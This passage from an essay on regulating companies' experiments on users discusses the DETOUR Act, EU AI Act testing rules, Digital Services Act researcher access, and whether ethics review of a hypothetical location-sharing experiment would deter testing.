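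The DETOUR Act would also have required companies to tell users at least every 90 days about research that included their data. A review board with the power to veto studies would have had to register with the FTC and disclose its members' names, pay and conflicts of interest. The company would still have chosen the board, but the FTC would have made rules to keep it independent. The bill did not pass, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct (*DETOUR Act*, 2023).

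The bill would have covered the emotional contagion experiment but probably not the location experiment, which is meant to change what friends can see, not how anyone feels. An earlier draft of the U.S. Senate's *DETOUR Act*, from 2021, had a broader definition that included the study of people's observable actions, so it would have been more likely to cover the location experiment.

The 2023 version also had a serious flaw in its treatment of teenagers. Nobody under 17 could have given valid consent, and the bill did not say that a parent could consent for them. A company might therefore have been unable to test whether a calmer feed made 15-year-olds happier, because the test would have been an attempt to alter their emotions. The company could still have given all of them the calmer feed without testing it.

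### European rules on testing AI and sharing data

The European Union's AI Act requires consent and official approval for some experiments. The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. A company that wants to test such a system on real people before putting it on the market must get a national authority to approve its plan, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The trial can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length.

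People must agree to take part after learning what the trial is for and how long it will last. They can leave at any time and ask the company to delete their data. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Consent is not required in police work when asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

Reversibility is a sensible condition for a hiring tool, because a person can review an application that the software rejected. The location experiment couldn't meet that condition, because once a stalker learns an address, the disclosure can't be undone. The Act's consent rule wouldn't apply to that experiment anyway, because showing friends a map is not on the list of high-risk uses and may not involve AI.

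These testing rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties on finished high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. Those duties are in a separate chapter of the Act, so for a while a company may have to meet more conditions to test a hiring tool than to sell it.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study harm without running a new experiment. Since 29 October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data safe. The research must concern risks to society, such as risks to privacy or mental wellbeing.

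The most valuable data outsiders can ask for may be the results of A/B tests the platform has already run. If a network once varied the detail of its map to see which version people used more, outsiders could ask for the records and check whether complaints of harassment differed between the groups. They would get the benefits of random assignment without exposing anyone to anything new. Records of who chose which setting would be much less useful, because people who fear a stalker are more likely to hide their location.

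A platform can object that giving researchers access to the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, and propose an alternative. Platforms may also resist giving access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public. Users don't choose whether to be in the dataset, so the regulator's check on security has to provide much of the protection that consent would otherwise provide.

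### Who would review the location experiment?

In the United States, the answer depends on who runs it.

| Who runs it | Who reviews it first | Must users consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A university | Its review board | Yes, unless the board waives consent |
| A company | Its own staff, if anyone | Not under the Common Rule |
| Both, with academics helping to design it | The university's board, and perhaps the company's staff | Yes, unless the board waives consent |
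| A company, which later gives academics coded records | Perhaps only the company's staff | Not under the Common Rule |

A university would normally have to review the experiment even if it ran entirely on the company's servers. Washington and Lee University's *Institutional Review Board for Research with Human Participants*, for example, requires approval whether research happens on or off campus.

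A company running the experiment on its own would still have to obey other laws. If it had promised users that friends would see only their neighbourhood, showing their exact position could be a deceptive practice, and the FTC could act, but it would usually learn about the experiment afterwards. In the EU, the company would probably have to produce a written assessment of the privacy risks beforehand, but it would usually write the assessment itself.

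Review is easiest to get wrong when a company and academics run a study jointly. The academics could help plan the experiment and then describe the company's records as existing data, much as happened with Cornell. The federal guidance on coded records should not allow this, because it excludes information collected specifically for the study. If the academics helped choose whose location to reveal, they should need their board's approval.

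### Would more review mean fewer tests?

Companies and their defenders object that companies will launch changes untested if testing requires committee review and launching does not. Thomke (2020), in *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*, warns that too much scrutiny may slow experiments "to a trickle".

The numbers can favour this objection heavily. Suppose a network with ten million users plans to make its map more precise. There is a one-in-five chance that the change is harmful, and if it is, it will lead to the stalking of one user in 1,000. Without a test, the expected number of victims is:

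launching untested = 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000

A test on 1 per cent of users would harm 20 people on average. If the change is harmful, suppose the test has an 80 per cent chance of revealing it, and the company then drops the change:

testing first = 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 9,900 = 416

Testing spares about 1,584 people from harm on average, while a review that protected everyone in the test would spare only 20. If the review led the company to skip the test one time in fifty, it would do more harm than good. This count doesn't include any wrong done to the people in the test, but a company that launches the change on everybody without testing it also ignores whether it wrongs them.

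The calculation assumes that the company drops a change when it proves harmful, but some companies test harmful changes in order to adopt them. Meyer describes an experiment at a casino company run by Gary Loveman, an economist. The company set up two groups of identical slot machines, one keeping 5 per cent of what gamblers bet and the other 7 per cent. Gamblers used both equally and lost more on the second. The company then set all its machines to 7 per cent, and eventually made more than $300 million from the change. Those gamblers would have been better off if a committee had greatly slowed the experiment.

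Review also seems unlikely to make companies give up testing, because they make so much money from it. Meyer predicts that if regulators imposed the Common Rule on companies, the companies would relabel their research as product improvement and publish less of it. That is more plausible, and it is a good reason not to base the duty to seek review on whether a study aims at general knowledge.

Review can also be lighter when the harm is reversible. In 2000 Amazon charged customers different prices for the same DVDs, and some accused it of discrimination. Thomke reports that Jeff Bezos called the test a mistake and promised that in any future price test, everyone would end up paying the lowest price. A refund largely repairs that kind of harm, so a test that guarantees one hardly needs committee review. A company can't undo the exposure of someone's location, so a change that exposes it needs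 committee review whether the company calls it a test, an update or a launch.

If a company needs the same review to launch a change as to test it, skipping the test doesn't avoid the review. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook works roughly this way, because the company must carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product before introducing it. An outside assessor periodically checks the programme as a whole, but Facebook's own staff still review each change. The settlement also binds only Facebook's parent company, so a rival could make the same change without a review.
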